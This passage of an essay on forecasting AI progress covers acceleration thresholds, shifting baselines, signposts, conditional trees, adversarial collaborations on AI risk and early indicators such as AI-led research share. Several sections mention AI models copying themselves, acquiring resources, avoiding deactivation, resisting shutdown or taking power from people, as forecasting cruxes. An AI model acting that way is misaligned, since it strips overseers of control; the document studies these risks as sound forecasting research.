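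The rule would rarely raise a false alarm. Suppose each score has a random error of 3 points, as in the invented index, and the true rate stays at 16.4 points a year. A model would have to gain about 20 points in three months to trigger the alarm, but its expected gain is 4, so the chance is below one in 10,000. But even if the rate doubled, a single model would have only about a 0.2% chance of triggering it. A company could make four years of progress in one year without crossing the threshold, so forecasters who want early warning need a much more sensitive test.

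The formula also cannot show whether AI caused an acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends checking whether scores on AI research benchmarks have also risen unusually fast, and whether the company has suddenly used more computing power. It adds that faster progress might call for more safety measures whatever its cause, because the risks from hacking and biological weapons would grow sooner.

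Another weakness is that the calculation relies on release dates. Ideally it would use the dates on which models became available inside the company, but these are often secret. A developer that finished a model early could delay its release until the calculated rate fell below the limit. External auditors might therefore need to measure capability before release.

### Baselines that move

Updating the baseline every year can stop the five-times rule from detecting a change, just as it can with a cumulative-sum chart. Suppose a company's index gains 14 points in the first year, and the gain doubles every year after that.

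| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | – | – |
| 2 | 28 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 56 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 112 | 2 times | 8 times |

The company crosses the five-times threshold in the fourth year if it uses a fixed baseline, but never crosses it if it compares each year only with the one before, however fast progress becomes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests a fixed baseline of either 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic's policy used until early 2026, or 2024 alone, which OpenAI uses.

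Anthropic's descriptions of its June models show how a baseline can shift. The detailed results placed Mythos 5 about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview. But the summary, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, described that model's capabilities as on the expected trend. Both statements can be true if Anthropic had raised its expectations to include the jump in April. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that the company's best models were still well above the line it had used two months earlier. Anthropic kept the old line in its July chart, so readers of the full results could compare the two.

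A fixed baseline becomes less informative with age. In Epoch AI's public index, the rate of progress was about 6 points a year before reasoning models and about 14 afterwards. An alarm set at five times the baseline rate would trigger at 32 points a year with the earlier baseline and at 71 with the later one. The earlier baseline would make the alarm much easier to trigger, partly because of an acceleration that is already known. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting the current rate as a multiple of both a fixed period's rate and the previous year's. In the fourth year of the example, they would report that the rate of progress was eight times the original and twice the previous year's.

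## Tests and signposts set in advance

Forecasters can choose signposts, which are observable events that they accept in advance as evidence for one model of progress over another. They write down how likely each event is under each model, and this determines how much the event should later change their forecast. Committing in advance prevents them from deciding what a result means only after seeing it, which would let them always claim that progress is on trend, much as a company can by repeatedly raising its baseline.

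### How much a signpost should count

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the abrupt view, that capability can leap well beyond what earlier trends suggest, and 80% to the gradual view. The signpost is that, before the end of 2027, some developer's best model gains a year's worth of progress in three months. The forecaster gives this a 60% chance if the abrupt view is right and a 10% chance if the gradual view is right.

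chance of the event = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

abrupt view if the event happens = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

abrupt view if it does not happen = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 20%, which is where the forecaster started.

The 10% is the easiest number to revise after the event. A defender of the gradual view might argue that such gains were always fairly likely and put the chance at 40%, in which case the probability of the abrupt view rises only to 27%. That argument may be correct, but a written record shows that the forecaster changed the number after seeing the result.

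A signpost changes the probability that a view is right but does not settle the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which ties each indicator to a disagreement among forecasters, notes that it is tempting to treat them as "trip wires" for automatic responses. Even after the event in the example, the gradual view still has a 40% chance of being right. Signposts also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, the same work described leading models as well below expert level on the FrontierMath problems, and by September the best score was 94%.

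The Forecasting Research Institute ranks signposts by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about the final question they would remove on average. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. A signpost's value is the current H minus the average H after the forecaster learns how the signpost resolved. Dividing that value by the current H gives the share of uncertainty removed, shown here for three invented signposts that all start from a 20% probability.

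| Signpost | Chance under the abrupt view | Chance under the gradual view | Abrupt view if it happens | Abrupt view if it does not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 21% |
| Dramatic but rare | 6% | 0.1% | 94% | 19% | 3% |
| Likely either way | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% | 1% |

The rare event would almost settle the question if it happened, but it probably never will, and its absence is very weak evidence. It still belongs on a watch list because watching for it takes little effort. But a forecaster who lists only events of this kind could go for years without having to change their mind.

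### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a method for finding informative signposts, which they tested between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. They then named events that would change this estimate, usually at three successive dates, and gave a new estimate for each event, assuming it had happened. These answers form a tree with a number on every branch.

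The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle later. For example, they turned "AI takes power away from people" into a list of measurable events, such as AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their forecast of extinction.

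McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.3% |
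| AI takes administrative power away from people | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Success of OpenAI's "superalignment" safety project | Platforms | 0.3% |
| AI matches human intelligence | Platforms | 0.1% |

The comparison was fairly easy to win because the platforms had not chosen their questions for this purpose. Even the best question removed only about 6% of the uncertainty. All the scores came from eight people, who made some of their estimates in less than a minute. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened the four most informative questions to the public.

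A bigger problem for detecting filtering is that the scores measure how far people expect to change their minds. Nobody can check whether they do until the events happen or the deadlines pass, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up from 2030. A tree about the pace of progress could be checked much earlier. Its final question might be whether the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by more than 28 points in 2028, with signposts every three months until then.

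### Sceptics and worriers in the same study

The Institute also asked people who disagreed about AI to choose signposts together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration (a study that opponents carry out jointly under rules meant to keep it fair), which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

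The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and more careful forecasts, taking about an hour, on four questions.

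The forecasts changed very little. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the political reaction to AI that spring, not to the discussions.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. For the pair of participants in the middle of the ranking on this question, it worked like this:

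| | Sceptic's forecast | Concerned participant's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the study | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The two participants would disagree more if evaluators found the abilities. The gap narrows on average, by about 1 percentage point or 5%, only because both think the evaluators will probably find nothing, which would reassure the concerned participant. The median sceptic would have responded more strongly than the sceptic in this pair, moving from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities.

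One crux came close to a question about a sudden jump in capability, namely whether by 2030 the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month. The median concerned participant gave this a 15% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and both groups tended to see it as a sign that AI could improve itself. Even so, this crux would remove only about 1% of the median pair's disagreement. The question of whether AI would raise American economic growth to 4% a year had no value for the median member of either group.

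This stubbornness does not prove filtering. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, so Rosenberg and colleagues could not have found large average movements among the sceptics. Both groups could also summarise the other's arguments well, and eight weeks of discussion supplied more arguments than new observations. But the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which is a standing model, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments against it. The disagreement was also largely about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the other group's was 2045.

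Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. These experts were superforecasters for the sceptics and AI safety researchers for the concerned participants. Well-informed peers may have seen something new, so it is reasonable to learn from them. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, the whole group will react late. Opinions therefore make poor signposts unless some members commit to reacting first.

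Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that people's expectations affect how they read a crux. A worried person who is told that an AI resisted being shut down might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine an incident that only technically met the definition. A forecaster can therefore accept a signpost in advance and still explain it away later. Precise wording helps, which is one reason McCaslin and colleagues spent so much effort on it.

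Academic adversaries do not often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, and classed about 34% of the answers as yes, 24% as no and 41% as "complicated". Answers were often "complicated" because each side had learned when its theory applied.

### Choosing warning signs from a map

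Interviews identify events that people already consider important. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, instead propose looking for events that make many others possible. Experts list the milestones on the way to some outcome and draw arrows showing which depend on which. The milestones that support the most others become the warning signs, or canaries, named after the birds miners used to detect bad air. As an example, they cite the training methods behind neural networks, which arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

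Suppose an AI needs four abilities to do research alone: planning long projects, running experiments, interpreting results and noticing its own mistakes. If the first three depend on the fourth, scores on a test of noticing mistakes could rise rapidly while scores for complete research projects were still near zero. A forecaster who had mapped these dependencies in advance would know to watch that test.

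Cremer and Whittlestone applied the method to two outcomes: language models harming democracy, and AI matching people at most tasks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reports that the milestones that stood out for the second outcome were internal representations, memory and the ability to account for things that cannot be observed directly. These milestones are harder to use than a benchmark because reasonable people could disagree for years about whether an AI has good internal representations.

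Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype. A map reflects its makers' assumptions, so a team that expects AI to progress by slowly accumulating skills may leave out an important shortcut. It would help to have people with opposing views draw separate maps, since a milestone that is a hub on both is a safer choice of signpost. Researchers could also test the method by asking for maps based only on what experts knew in 2018, then checking whether the hubs improved before the abilities that depended on them.

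### Techniques against one-sided judgement

Signposts do not help with results that nobody anticipated, so forecasters also need a way to judge those fairly. The simplest technique with experimental support is to consider the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment in which students had been harsher on studies they disagreed with. They asked some participants whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite. This reduced the bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did. A forecaster who doubts a benchmark after a surprising score could likewise ask whether they would have raised the same objections if the score had landed on the trend line.

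Analysis of competing hypotheses is a technique from American intelligence work. Analysts draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, mark where they conflict, and favour the explanation with the fewest conflicts. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it in 2019 by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

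The technique also works poorly for AI trends, because a high score rarely rules out steady growth. If a result has a 20% chance under steady growth and an 80% chance after a slope break, an analyst could fairly mark it as compatible with both. After three such results, the table would still favour neither explanation, whereas recording the probabilities would show that together the results favour a break by 64 to 1.

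### Signs that may appear before benchmark scores

If AI starts to speed up AI research, the change should show up in how companies work before it shows up in the models they release. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of such changes, reporting that its AI model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

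A rise that steep looks like a sudden change, but its effect on the pace of research could still be small. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of the work done by AI)

| Share done by AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The formula leaves out AI's help with the work that people still lead, which would raise the speed-up, and the wait for computing power, which would lower it. In the formula, most of the acceleration comes late, when the share is already high. Such an index could therefore give early warning, because it can climb for months while capability scores stay on trend. The index does not measure the strength of the feedback loop, which also depends on how much capability the faster research produces and how much that capability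 speeds up research in turn.

The index has two obvious weaknesses. Anthropic reports on itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings. If newer models rate more generously, the index could rise without any change in the work. An outside auditor could check for this by having one fixed model and some human raters score the same sample of work from February and August.

A company's revenue is easier to verify than its staff's estimates of their own productivity, but it is a less direct indicator because it depends on prices and sales and does not reflect models the company has not released. The AI Futures Project now uses revenue figures in its forecasts, and a question about revenue from deep learning was among the most informative in the conditional trees study.

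Keeping models private could become more common. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of these, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Among the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release such systems, half expected them to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave more mixed answers. The sample leaned towards people interested in the subject, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited partly through publications on self-improving AI.

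Twelve interviewees mentioned that releasing a model would help competitors as a reason to withhold it, and ten mentioned limited computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If so, the case for withholding AI gets stronger as it becomes better at research, and forecasters would see little public evidence of progress just as it sped up. Ten interviewees mentioned companies' need for revenue and investment as a reason to release models.

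A delay between finishing and releasing models could hide a company's progress from the public. If that progress had doubled to 28 index points a year and the company released models six months after finishing them, its latest public model would be 14 points behind its latest internal one. Forecasters could treat a growing delay as a signpost, but they would have to allow for other causes, such as the worries about hacking that kept Claude Mythos Preview restricted.

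### A test for filtering

The procedure below combines these methods to test whether a particular forecaster filters evidence. It is not a published protocol, and it needs a pilot study before anyone relies on it.

The forecaster freezes the baseline in advance by recording the expected trend, the usual scatter around it, the data behind both and the edition of the index. For the invented index used earlier, the trend might be 14 points a year with a scatter of 3 points. The forecaster can refit the trend later, but records the new fit in a separate column.

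The forecaster writes down how probable each range of results would be under each rival model. This table compares a continuing trend with a rate of progress that doubled six months earlier, which would put the average AI model 7 points above the old trend line.

| Next model's score | Chance if the trend continues | Chance if the rate has doubled | Weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 points above trend | 84% | 9% | 9 to 1 against a break |
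| 3 to 6 points above | 14% | 28% | 2 to 1 for a break |
| More than 6 points above | 2% | 63% | 28 to 1 for a break |

A forecaster can also filter out evidence at this stage, by giving the old trend such a wide range that no result could count against it. Scoring these probabilities as forecasts in their own right guards against this. A forecaster who says that results more than 6 points above trend are common under steady growth will score badly if steady growth continues and such results are rare.

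Before the forecaster sees a result, other people rate the test's reliability blind. They see the number of questions, the attempts allowed and the precautions against training on the answers, but not the developer, the model or the score. Their ratings determine how far to discount the likelihoods. This may not work with famous benchmarks, because experts may recognise a test from its description and guess which release prompted the question. The organisers could ask raters to guess the source and discard ratings from those who guess correctly.

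**Compare the forecaster's change with the calculated one.** The measure is

share of evidence used = log(change in the forecaster's odds) ÷ log(change in odds implied by the blind ratings)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability of a slope break, and three surprising results should raise it to 55% after the discount for unreliable tests. That multiplies the odds by about 23. A forecaster who moves only to 10% roughly doubles the odds, which is about a quarter of the warranted update when measured in log odds.

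A share of one quarter could reflect slow updating, so the organisers also need the same person's share for disappointing AI results and for surprises in an unrelated field. Filtering is the more likely explanation if the share is low only when AI beats the trend.

Psychologists have measured rigidity in roughly this way, as a failure to update on evidence. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, ran two preregistered American studies with 6,181 participants. The studies were about political ideology, and the measure might give different results for professional forecasters, who have practice at updating and a public record to protect.

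The organisers can also score the forecasts later, since the forecaster may have had a good reason for caution that the raters missed. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if a break has occurred and 0.01 if it has not, while the calculated 55% scores 0.20 and 0.30. A single outcome would therefore mostly reward whoever was on the right side, and the organisers would need many surprises to learn whether the discounting was wise.

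Real slope breaks are too rare to test forecasters on, but a pilot could use disguised data. Some forecasters would see the index scores from 2024 labelled as AI capability, and others would see the same numbers labelled as the output of a factory process. If the second group recognised the break sooner, the difference would have to come from what the first group believed about AI. That belief might be justified, such as knowing that developers train for benchmarks, so the organisers would also have to ask forecasters for their reasons. Forecasters who know about the check for bias may also be more careful than usual. If so, the test would understate their bias in ordinary work.
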